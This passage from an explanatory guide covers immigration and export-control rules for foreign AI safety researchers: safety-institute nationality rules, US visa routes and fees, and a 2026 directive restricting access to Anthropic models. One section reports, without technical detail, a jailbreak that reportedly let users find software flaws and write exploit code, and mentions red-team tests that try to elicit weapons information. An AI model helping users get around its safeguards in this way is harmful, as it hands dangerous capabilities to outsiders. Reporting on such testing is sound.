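A Brazilian policy analyst would have a much harder time, because AISI's non-technical jobs follow the standard nationality rules. Brazil is not in the Commonwealth, so the analyst would need a certificate or a British passport, however long they had lived in London. A Kenyan analyst with permission to work in Britain could apply immediately, but would face the same vetting periods as the engineer.

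### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Besides permanent officials, it employs temporary and contract staff, including many of its technical specialists. EU staff law requires temporary and contract staff to be citizens of an EU country unless the Commission authorises an exception. Candidates have no right to an exception, so most people without EU citizenship can expect to be refused.

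The rule depends only on citizenship, so a Turkish engineer with permanent residence in Germany doesn't meet it, even after 20 years in Berlin. A Maltese citizen who grew up in Sydney does, and needs no visa to move to Brussels. British citizens have not met the rule since Brexit unless they also hold an EU nationality.

The Commission also takes on seconded national experts, who work in Brussels for a limited period while their home employer, usually a public body, keeps paying them. They normally have to be citizens of an EU country or of Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland, although the Commission can make exceptions here too. A Norwegian civil servant who can't take an ordinary contract at the AI Office may therefore be able to work there on secondment.

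Other foreigners can work for universities and companies that do research or testing for the Commission. Those organisations hire under their own countries' employment and immigration law, so an Indian researcher at a Dutch university could work on an AI Office project without being a Commission employee.

### Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Ministries run the Canadian and Australian institutes, so general civil service law applies to their employees. Foreigners can apply for Canadian federal jobs that are open to the public, but the law gives preference to veterans first and then to Canadian citizens and permanent residents. A foreigner abroad is unlikely to get a job if a qualified Canadian has applied. Permanent residents compete on the same terms as citizens, so Canada is considerably more open than the US to immigrants who have already settled. The Canadian institute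 also funds research at universities, where this preference does not apply.

Australian law requires public servants to be citizens unless the head of the agency considers it appropriate to hire a non-citizen. This exception leaves more to one person's judgement than the American one does. Jobs that need a security clearance have a further citizenship requirement, which the government waives only in exceptional cases.

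Research organisations host the other three institutes. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body whose staff are not civil servants, so the civil service's nationality restrictions do not automatically apply to them. South Korea's is in ETRI, a government-funded electronics research centre. Singapore's grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which can hire foreign researchers who get a work pass.

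A foreigner looking for government-backed safety research may therefore have a better chance at a research organisation than at a ministry, even within the same country. Any of these employers can add nationality or security conditions to a particular job. In Tokyo or Seoul, the working language may rule out more applicants than the law does.

### Citizenship rules exclude people, while residence rules delay them

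CAISI and the EU AI Office exclude most foreigners unless they naturalise. A Brazilian could do excellent research in Berkeley or Brussels for ten years without getting any closer to an ordinary job at either office. People from countries that do not allow dual citizenship, such as India and China, would also have to give up their original citizenship to naturalise. Under a residence rule, the same Brazilian gets closer to a clearance with each year in London and can do less sensitive work at AISI in the meantime.

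The US uses citizenship to test both allegiance and whether a person's background can be checked. Britain treats these separately. Eligibility for most vetted jobs depends on residence, and ministers reserve the posts they think require allegiance for UK nationals.

The British approach is riskier at the start because a recent arrival with only a basic check may learn how an unreleased model behaves. AISI accepts some of that risk to recruit from a much larger pool of technical candidates. Its reserved job in chemical and biological testing shows that it restricts jobs by subject as well as by classification.

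For an individual, the length of a residency requirement matters as much as the kind of rule. A researcher who plans to spend three years in Britain could do a year of Secret-level work if the requirement were two years, but would leave long before becoming eligible if it were ten. For that researcher, a ten-year requirement has the same effect as a citizens-only rule.

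## Which US employers can sponsor a visa for a safety researcher?

Almost any US employer can seek a visa for a foreign safety researcher, but some are much more likely to get one. Frontier labs usually have to be selected in the H-1B lottery before they can apply. Universities and many research nonprofits are exempt from the lottery and can apply at any time of year.

In 2026, a new H-1B lottery system favours highly paid workers, which helps the labs, while a proposed $103,265 fee would help universities and research nonprofits, which would not have to pay it. A researcher without an H-1B may still be able to work in the US as a recent student, an exchange visitor or a person of "extraordinary ability", unless an entry ban applies to their nationality.

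### From registration to the first day of work

The H-1B covers jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Research and engineering jobs in AI safety usually qualify. An operations job open to graduates in any subject may not, which is one reason employers are more willing to sponsor technical staff.

The annual cap is 85,000: 65,000 visas for all applicants and another 20,000 for people with a master's or higher degree from a US university. In 2026, an employer subject to the cap had to follow these steps:

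1. The employer registered the candidate online between 4 and 19 March, giving the job's occupation, location and wage level. Registration cost $215, up from $10 in earlier years, according to the law firm Adams and Reese.
2. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, selected candidates by lottery. It announced the end of the selection on 31 March in USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Initial Registration Selection Process Completed* (2026).
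3. The employer of a selected candidate filed an application with the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the going rate for the job. It then sent the petition itself to USCIS. The National Law Review gives the deadline as 30 June, 90 days after filing opened.
4. Candidates with approved petitions could start work on 1 October. Those already in the US could usually change their status without leaving, while those abroad had to get a visa from a US consulate.

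Under this calendar, a researcher abroad who received a lab's offer in May 2026 had already missed registration. The next lottery is due in March 2027, so the earliest H-1B start date would be October 2027, about 17 months after the offer. According to Wolfsdorf Rosenthal's *H-1B Cap Reached*, unselected registrations expire, and the employer has to register the person again the following year.

An H-1B normally lasts up to three years, and its holder can extend it to six. During that time, a holder who won the lottery can move to another employer without entering it again.

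### How the weighted lottery works

Until 2025, candidates in the same pool had equal odds whatever their salary. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026* describes the new system, which gives each candidate one to four entries in the lottery. The number depends on where their salary falls among the four wage levels that the Department of Labor sets for each occupation in each area. Level I is roughly what a beginner earns, and Level IV what a very experienced worker earns.

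The number of lottery entries depends on the highest wage level that the offered salary reaches, so a lab can get four entries for a new graduate if it pays enough. A nonprofit might offer a more experienced person a lower salary and get only two. The salary needed for each level varies by place, so the same offer may earn fewer entries in San Francisco than in a cheaper city.

Extra entries raise a candidate's chance of selection, but less than proportionally, because USCIS can select each person only once. If each entry has a chance *q* of success, a candidate with *k* entries has about a 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* chance of selection, since they lose only if every entry fails. If *q* is 0.2, four entries give a 59% chance, about three times the chance with one entry.

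The table compares this example with the government's forecast for the 2026 lottery, as reproduced in Immi-USA's *H-1B Visa Lottery 2026-27 Chances*, and with the selection rate in that lottery among clients of a single law firm, Manifest Law.

| Wage level | Entries | Example (*q* = 0.2) | Government forecast | Manifest Law's clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 20% | 15% | 24.5% |
| II | 2 | 36% | 31% | 50.0% |
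| III | 3 | 49% | 46% | 69.2% |
| IV | 4 | 59% | 61% | 65.2% |

The forecast exaggerates the advantage of high pay because it multiplies the Level I chance by two, three and four to get the chances for Levels II, III and IV. With the same number of candidates and selections, the formula above gives about 17%, 31%, 43% and 53% for Levels I to IV. This calculation ignores the separate allocation for people with US advanced degrees, who have better odds at every level.

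The law firm's clients did better than the forecast at every level. They are not a representative sample, and the lower rate at Level IV than at Level III is probably due to small numbers. But the odds probably were better than forecast, because the forecast assumed about 321,000 candidates and employers submitted only 211,600 registrations, down from 343,981 the year before. If USCIS selected about 120,000 people, as it did in the previous lottery, more than half of the candidates were selected. The previous year's rate was about 35%, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

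USCIS has released only part of its data. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level and that 71.5% of the people selected had US advanced degrees, up from 57% a year earlier. These figures don't give the odds at each level because they leave out the number of candidates who weren't selected. They suggest, though, that a well-paid researcher with an American PhD now has much better prospects than a junior policy analyst with a foreign bachelor's degree.

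### The $100,000 fee and the courts

Before September 2025, employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in government fees for an H-1B. President Trump then imposed a $100,000 payment by proclamation. The courts have since disagreed about whether it is legal:

- On 19 September 2025, the president issued the proclamation. A month later, USCIS clarified that the fee applied only to new petitions for people outside the US, so a student already in the country could usually switch to an H-1B without it.
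- On 23 December 2025, a federal court in Washington ruled that the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners covered the fee. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, is appealing.
- On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had sued. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports the judge's finding that the fee was a tax that Congress had not authorised. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the fee then came back into force for a few weeks while the government asked a higher court for help.
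- On 24 July, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling. The judges thought the government had not shown that it was likely to win its appeal, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.
- On 18 September, the president extended the fee by a year, to 21 September 2027.
- On 30 September, Judge Haywood Gilliam in Oakland issued a second order against it. As Ramesh (2026), in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, explains, this ruling concerned the government's failure to follow the required rule-making procedure.

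Employers are therefore not currently paying the fee. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* described the fee on 23 November as suspended while the cases continue.

The fee could still return, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has said it would collect it again if the courts allowed it. The First Circuit only refused to suspend the June ruling, though some accounts say it upheld the ruling. According to NPZ Law Group's *The $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Blocked Again* (2026), written arguments in that appeal were due to finish on 16 October. If the appeals courts in Boston and Washington disagree, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

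The proclamation did not exempt universities or nonprofits. If the fee returned, a professor bringing a postdoctoral researcher from Toronto on an H-1B could face the same $100,000 charge as a lab.

### The proposed $103,265 fee

The fee DHS proposed in August has a different legal basis and would affect more people, because it would also cover students already in the US. DHS calculated the fee by dividing $8.78 billion of immigration costs at six agencies by 85,000 petitions.

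In early December the fee was still a proposal. The public comment period closed on 24 September, and Ogletree Deakins (2026) expects the fee to apply to petitions filed in 2027 if DHS makes the rule final. Employers might therefore have to decide in March whether to register a candidate without knowing what a petition will cost in April.

The fee is also likely to face a legal challenge. Immigration law lets DHS charge enough to recover the full cost of processing applications. Earlier fees generally covered only USCIS's costs, while this one would also fund work such as immigration court hearings and labour inspections. AIP describes this reading of the law as new. Even if a court accepted it, the court would still have to consider whether H-1B employers can be charged such a large share of these costs.

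H-1B extensions, changes of employer and petitions outside the cap would be exempt from the new fee, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). A researcher who already holds a lottery-based H-1B would therefore become more attractive to hire, since a new employer could avoid both the lottery and the fee. A lab that hired someone from abroad could have to pay both six-figure fees, a total of $203,265, if the older one also came back.

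Alston & Bird (2026) point out that the proposed fee makes no allowance for an employer's size or nonprofit status unless the employer is exempt from the cap. The effect on a small organisation could be severe. Suppose a lab pays a researcher a base salary of $400,000, while a small policy nonprofit pays an analyst $120,000:

| | Lab researcher | Nonprofit analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed salary | $400,000 | $120,000 |
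| Fee as a share of the first year's pay | 26% | 86% |
| Fee as a share of three years' pay | 9% | 29% |

These salaries are illustrative. A candidate can compare real ones by looking up employers' filings with the Department of Labor, which publishes the job title, location and offered wage. The filings leave out company shares, which can be a large part of a lab's pay, so they make the fee look larger relative to a lab's total pay than it is.

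The employer would pay the fee only after winning the lottery, so an unsuccessful registration would still cost $215. But the fee would be due before USCIS approved the petition, and USCIS does not normally refund fees if it denies the petition. A lab can bear that risk much more easily than a nonprofit with ten employees.

The fee could also improve the odds for candidates whose employers are willing to pay. DHS assumes employers would still use all 85,000 places, but many would probably stop registering junior staff, so labs would face less competition in the lottery.

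### Universities and research nonprofits outside the cap

In 2000, Congress exempted universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit or government research organisations from the H-1B cap. These employers therefore don't have to compete with large companies for a limited number of visas. A university can also hire a researcher in January without waiting for October.

Universities are the most dependable H-1B sponsors in AI safety because they are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, can use the exemption because its staff work for the University of California, Berkeley.

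An independent safety nonprofit has to prove that it has a suitable kind of federal tax-exempt status and that research is one of its fundamental activities. Until January 2025, the rules required an organisation to be "primarily" engaged in research. Research can now be one of several fundamental activities, which helps groups that also train people or advise governments. Publications, research staff and a research budget are useful evidence.

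METR appears to consider itself eligible, since it offers to file outside the lottery for technical staff. RAND also fits the definition well because of its large research programme. However, USCIS publishes no list of qualifying nonprofits and can re-examine an employer's eligibility with each petition. A group that mainly campaigns, makes grants or runs fellowships would have a weaker case. Some small safety groups are legally projects of a larger charity, in which case the charity normally has to qualify because it is the employer.

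An employee of a company can sometimes use the exemption too, but they must spend at least half their time on work that directly supports the research mission of a qualifying institution. A lab researcher on a long joint project at a university might meet this condition, but informal weekly meetings with a professor would not be enough.

The exemption is tied to the job, which is a serious drawback for people who want to join a lab later. A METR researcher who has never won the lottery would have to win it before moving to Anthropic on an H-1B, and Anthropic would also have to pay the new fee if it were in force. The researcher could take a second, part-time job at a company without entering the lottery, but only while keeping the METR job.

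| Employer | H-1B lottery for a first-time candidate | Proposed $103,265 fee | $100,000 fee, if it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Yes | Yes | For hires from abroad |
| University | No | No | For hires from abroad |
| Qualifying research nonprofit | No | No | For hires from abroad |
| Other nonprofit | Yes | Yes | For hires from abroad |

The exemption could become narrower. The law itself exempts research nonprofits, but regulations define what counts as one, and in 2025 DHS announced plans to revise those regulations. A nonprofit that qualifies today may not qualify for future hires.

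### Student work permission

Foreign students at US universities often start their careers through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in their field of study. It usually lasts one year after graduation. Graduates in certain science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects can get two more years, according to Ma and Hollingsworth (2026) in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students*.

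Graduates can use OPT to work at labs, nonprofits and universities, and the employer doesn't have to file a petition. For the two extra years, the employer must join E-Verify, the government's online system for checking work authorisation, and agree a training plan with the graduate. Very small nonprofits may need to set this up before they can keep a graduate for a second year.

The extra time greatly improves the H-1B odds. A computer science graduate with three years of OPT can usually enter three lotteries. In the example above, where each entry has a 20% chance, someone at Level I would have a 49% chance of winning at least once in three attempts, and someone at Level IV would have a 93% chance.

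In October 2026 the government proposed to make this route much more expensive. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge universities $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. Universities might try to recover the money from students or employers. The fees for a graduate who used all three years would total $100,000.

The total could be even higher for a student who did an internship before graduating. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that one student could trigger the fee at several stages and that the fee is unrelated to the cost of running the programme. DHS presents the fee mainly as a way to reduce fraud and protect American workers, which may make it harder to defend as an ordinary processing fee. The Chamber has an interest in opposing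 the fee because it represents many companies that hire these graduates, but its legal objection is similar to AIP's doubts about the H-1B fee.

DHS must still publish a final rule on the proposal before it can charge anyone. Comments closed on 9 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). If both proposals took effect, the fees for a graduate who used three years of OPT at a lab and then won the H-1B lottery would total $203,265. The same graduate could avoid both fees by going straight from university to an exempt nonprofit on an H-1B.

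A separate rule could delay graduates' start dates. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) explains that DHS planned to start setting fixed end dates for students' stays on 15 September. Many graduates would then need both an extension of stay and a work permit. A judge temporarily blocked a DHS rule on international students that month, so graduates may need to ask their university whether the fixed dates currently apply.

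### The O-1A for established researchers

The O-1A is a work visa for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, business, education or athletics. It has no annual cap or lottery, so an employer can apply at any time. The proposed H-1B fee would not affect it. It is often the best option for a lab that wants to hire an experienced researcher from abroad.

A candidate without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria:

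- nationally or internationally recognised awards;
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement;
- articles about the candidate's work in major media or professional publications;
- experience of judging other people's work;
- original contributions of major significance;
- scholarly articles;
- a critical role at a distinguished organisation;
- high pay.

Some of these criteria suit AI researchers well. Reviewing papers for a leading conference can count as judging, and publishing there can count as scholarly articles. A lab's salary offer may meet the pay criterion even if the candidate has never earned that much. Even when a candidate meets three criteria, USCIS still considers all the evidence together to decide whether the person is among the small percentage at the top of the field.

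A researcher with several widely cited papers on interpretability, regular reviewing work and a lab offer could have a strong case for an O-1A visa. An engineer who has spent five years on confidential projects might do equally good work but have little public evidence of it. New graduates and operations staff usually find it even harder to qualify. People who may need an O-1A later can prepare by publishing, accepting invitations to review and keeping records of both.

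An O-1A is initially valid for up to three years, and the employer can then apply for extensions. Legal costs are often higher than for an H-1B because the O-1A requires so much evidence, so a small nonprofit may prefer the cap-exempt H-1B if it qualifies.

### The J-1 and its two-year home rule

Universities often bring visiting researchers and postdocs to the US on the J-1 exchange visa, which NIST also uses for foreign guest researchers. A research scholar can stay for up to five years. An organisation needs State Department approval to run a J-1 programme, so most safety nonprofits would have to work with a university or another approved sponsor.

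Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. This rule applies in three situations:

- The US government or the person's home government paid for the exchange.
- The person's field is on the State Department's list of skills that their country needs.
- The person came for graduate medical training.

Many safety researchers can avoid the J-1 visa's two-year home-residence requirement. The State Department removed India and China from the skills list in December 2024, so the requirement normally doesn't apply to a privately funded researcher from either country. It does apply to a Brazilian postdoc on a Brazilian government scholarship, because of the government funding.

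A researcher who is subject to the rule could spend two years at Berkeley, receive an offer from METR and be unable to take an H-1B there, even though METR can skip the lottery. The researcher could ask for a waiver, or leave the US and apply at a consulate for an O-1 visa, which the rule does not cover. Asking about the funding before accepting the exchange is much easier than getting a waiver afterwards.

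### Short training programmes such as MATS

MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months of research, mainly in Berkeley and London. Because participants are trainees rather than ordinary employees, some foreigners may be able to come to Berkeley as short-term visitors.

US rules let business visitors attend seminars and do independent research, but not take a job or receive a US salary. Citizens of about 40 countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, can make such visits for up to 90 days without a visa. A 12-week programme lasts 84 days, so it just fits. An Indian or Brazilian participant would first need a visitor visa, and a long wait for a consular interview can make them miss the start.

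A stipend that covers living costs during independent research is easier to reconcile with visitor status than payment for work the programme directs. Because the right visa depends on these details, participants should follow the programme's written advice on which one to use and carry its invitation letter, though a border officer can still refuse to admit them.

A US university may also be able to authorise the placement as practical training for its foreign students. MATS has offered some participants an extension of several months. A person on a 90-day visit would need a different status to stay for the extension, or would have to do it outside the US.

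A visitor can interview for jobs during MATS but can't start one. Someone from Lagos or São Paulo who gets an offer from a Bay Area lab at the end of the programme still has to qualify for an O-1A or be selected in the H-1B lottery.

### What employers promise

Anthropic makes one of the clearest public commitments to visa sponsorship, subject to the limits on roles and candidates already described. Its legal help is valuable for an O-1A petition, where the quality of the evidence matters, but it can't improve a candidate's odds in the H-1B lottery.

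OpenAI and Google also sponsor foreign employees, and Google generally files for Google DeepMind's US staff. OpenAI's job advertisements have usually offered relocation assistance, which covers moving costs but is not a promise of visa sponsorship. The best public evidence of sponsorship at both companies is their Department of Labor filings. Several recent filings for research engineers are a good sign for another research engineer, but weak evidence that the company would sponsor a communications manager. A filing also doesn't prove that the person got a visa.

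METR's policy is more favourable than a lab's for technical staff because of the cap exemption, but much less favourable for everyone else. Other nonprofits' policies vary. A general statement such as "we can sponsor visas" leaves out the most important information, so it helps to ask whether the organisation is exempt from the cap, whether it has won an exempt petition before and what will happen if the first application fails.

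If an application fails, a lab can also employ the person at a foreign office and, after a year, apply to transfer them to the US on an L-1, a visa for managers and staff with specialised knowledge of the company. A nonprofit whose only office is in Berkeley can't do this.

### How nationality opens and closes routes

Some US work visas are reserved for citizens of particular countries. Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN if the job matches a profession on the TN list, Australians can use the E-3, and citizens of Chile and Singapore have a version of the H-1B with its own quota. None of these visas requires entering the regular H-1B lottery, so a Canadian computer scientist can be easier for a lab to hire than an equally qualified Indian.

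Entry bans narrow the options for some nationalities. A presidential proclamation that took effect on 1 January 2026 extended an earlier ban to 39 countries. For 19 of them, including Iran, Afghanistan, Syria and Myanmar, it suspended almost all new visas. For most of the others, including Nigeria and Venezuela, it suspended permanent immigration and visitor, student and exchange visas, but not H-1B or O-1 visas.

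The partial ban is hardest on people at the start of their careers. A well-known Nigerian researcher could still come to a lab on an O-1A, but a junior one would find it much harder to come for a PhD, a J-1 fellowship or MATS in Berkeley, which are the usual ways to build the record an O-1A requires.

The proclamation exempted green card holders, people who already had valid visas, and dual nationals travelling on the passport of an unlisted country. An Iranian-Canadian could therefore still apply as a Canadian. In early 2026, USCIS also put many applications on hold for citizens of the listed countries who were already in the US. Researchers among them could have trouble changing employers or extending their stay.

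In January 2026, the State Department also paused immigrant visas for citizens of 75 countries, including Brazil and Pakistan. The pause affected people seeking green cards from abroad but did not stop them from applying for temporary work visas.

Some restrictions are unrelated to immigration policy. BAL (2026), an immigration law firm, reported that on 9 November the US health authorities extended an entry ban linked to an Ebola outbreak for another 30 days. The president can also change the nationality lists at short notice, so candidates should check the State Department's current list before they resign or book a consular interview. Those who already hold a US visa should check the list again before travelling abroad.

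## Can foreign employees of US labs work on the most capable models?

A visa holder who joins a frontier lab can normally use and study its strongest models, including unreleased ones, without a government licence. Export law can still bar them from some tasks, mainly tests that try to get weapons-related information from a model. However, in June 2026 the government cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two best models for at least two weeks.

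### What the deemed-export rule covers

Two sets of US regulations contain a deemed-export rule, which can require a licence before a foreign person, such as a visa holder, sees controlled information at work. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian products with possible military uses, such as advanced chips. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data.

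"Technology" in the EAR means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled product. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to published material, so a foreign researcher can read papers and open-source code.

According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR determine a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the ITAR count every citizenship they have ever held. A former Chinese citizen who became Canadian and works in San Francisco on a visa is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR.

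A model's source code, weights or answers could contain controlled information. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can usually run the model. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In practice, a French engineer on a visa can normally work with a lab's weights without a licence.

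A model's answers are harder to manage because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. Just Security, a law and security site, gives code for a missile guidance system and schematics for an advanced radar part as examples. Khawam and Schnabel argue that such an answer can be subject to export controls even when the model is not. A lab could therefore break the law by showing an Indian researcher a single answer, even if hundreds of others were lawful.

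### Why safety testers face the most risk

Some safety staff spend every day testing whether unreleased models could help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, which involves trying to get the models to help. Most lab employees never make such requests. If a model does help, its answer may itself be controlled information. Testers also tend to use internal versions, which Khawam and Schnabel describe as typically more capable and less constrained than public ones.

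The risk has grown as models have improved. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules written to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be making such weapons more likely. For example, a lab might take foreign biologists off its tests to comply with the law, leaving fewer experts to look for dangerous abilities before a model is released.

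Other safety jobs carry less risk. A researcher who studies how models represent ideas, or how often they flatter users, will rarely produce anything on a control list. They would need a licence only if the government controlled access to the model itself, as it did in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to any "foreign person" in the world, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department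 Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The two models are versions of the same underlying system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable was publicly available with safeguards, while Mythos went to fewer users with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

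The controls then came off in two steps:

- **26 June.** A second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for selected partner organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.
- **30 June.** A third letter ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

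Anthropic's foreign staff therefore needed a licence to use either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for the first two weeks. They needed one for Fable 5 for another four days, even though it has more safeguards than Mythos 5.

The directive also restricted exports to every country, so it appears to have covered Anthropic's London staff, whatever their nationality. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and would have needed a licence to continue.

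The partners in the second letter were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That probably excluded most nonprofits and universities that do safety research. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so a similar order could damage their work more in future.

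### Whether the directive covered green card holders

The directive almost certainly did not cover green card holders, although public statements suggested that it did. Anthropic wrote that the directive applied to any "foreign national", which in everyday English includes permanent residents, and Fortune (2026) described the affected staff as "non-citizen employees".

The letter itself used the legal term "foreign person". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the term to a definition in the EAR that excludes lawful residents. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the EAR, mixes the two terms in its FAQs, writing "foreign national" but exempting green card holders in the same sentence.

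Green card holders who used the models as ordinary customers still lost access when Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. In a future case, a lab with 90 minutes to comply might also block all non-citizens because that is quicker than checking who has a green card. A permanent resident who loses access this way should ask the lab to check the legal definition.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

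The letter did not describe a specific threat. Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

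Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic thought no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

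Neither side's account explains why Anthropic's foreign employees were dangerous. A jailbreak matters because it gives outsiders abilities that safeguards would otherwise block, but some employees already worked with versions that had fewer safeguards. The government also lifted the restrictions on employees before those on the public, which suggests that employees were not its main concern. A more careful process might have exempted them from the start. In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

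### Doubts about the government's legal power

Most of the legal doubts concern whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers without seeing the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. The department would probably not need the bill if it already had that power.

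The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. A British employee therefore needed a licence, even though Britain isn't one of those countries.

The government also has some good arguments. Competitors can train their own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation, so officials could argue that access gives away the technology. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the view that it is prudent to stop a risky export first and settle the technical dispute later. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that courts also tend to give the government leeway on national security.

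These doubts offer less protection to lab staff than to customers. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to a model's weights probably is a release of technology. A narrower order covering only the weights would be easier to defend in court and still keep many foreign engineers from doing their jobs.

The courts may not settle the matter soon. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often sends chip companies confidential letters of this type, usually about particular buyers, and broader public restrictions often follow.

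### What a lab can do instead of excluding people

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that limit who may see what. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

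Khawam and Schnabel recommend these plans for frontier labs, but would change them so that labs also record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. An aerospace firm can record which files an employee opens, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Records of these exchanges would deter misuse and help a lab report any violation to the government.

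They would also match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do:

| Employee's access | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work with no sensitive access | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Unreleased models, or chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tests | The above, plus a review of travel, contacts and business ties involving certain countries |
| Ability to move raw weights or switch off safeguards | More rigorous still, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

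For the top level, labs could borrow from the guidelines officials use for security clearances. The table is a proposal, and labs publish little about their actual practice. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, recommends programmes to detect insider threats. Such programmes can cover American staff too.

Some foreign employees will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach another country. They can approve the application on condition that the lab follows its control plan. Until they decide, the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work. The wait could be a serious problem for a tester, because a model may be ready for release before the licence arrives.

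### Why Chinese nationals face the hardest case

Licence exceptions in the EAR let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so a lab may need an individual licence for a Chinese researcher but not for a British one.

The ITAR are stricter than the EAR. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, and a lab can't always tell beforehand which of the two sets of rules will cover a model's answer. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as some chemical and biological tests. They would not bar Chinese nationals from general use of the models.

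Suppose a Chinese citizen with an American PhD joins a lab on an H-1B. They could probably study deception in an unreleased model, subject to closer vetting, but not test whether it can design a chemical weapon. Acquiring Canadian citizenship would help under the EAR but not under the ITAR, which would still count their Chinese citizenship. A green card would remove the restrictions under both, because its holder is no longer a foreign person.

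A foreign applicant for a testing job should therefore ask which evaluations the job includes and whether the lab has obtained licences for other people of their nationality. A lab that hasn't considered licensing may discover the problem only after the applicant has moved to California.

### Government help with vetting

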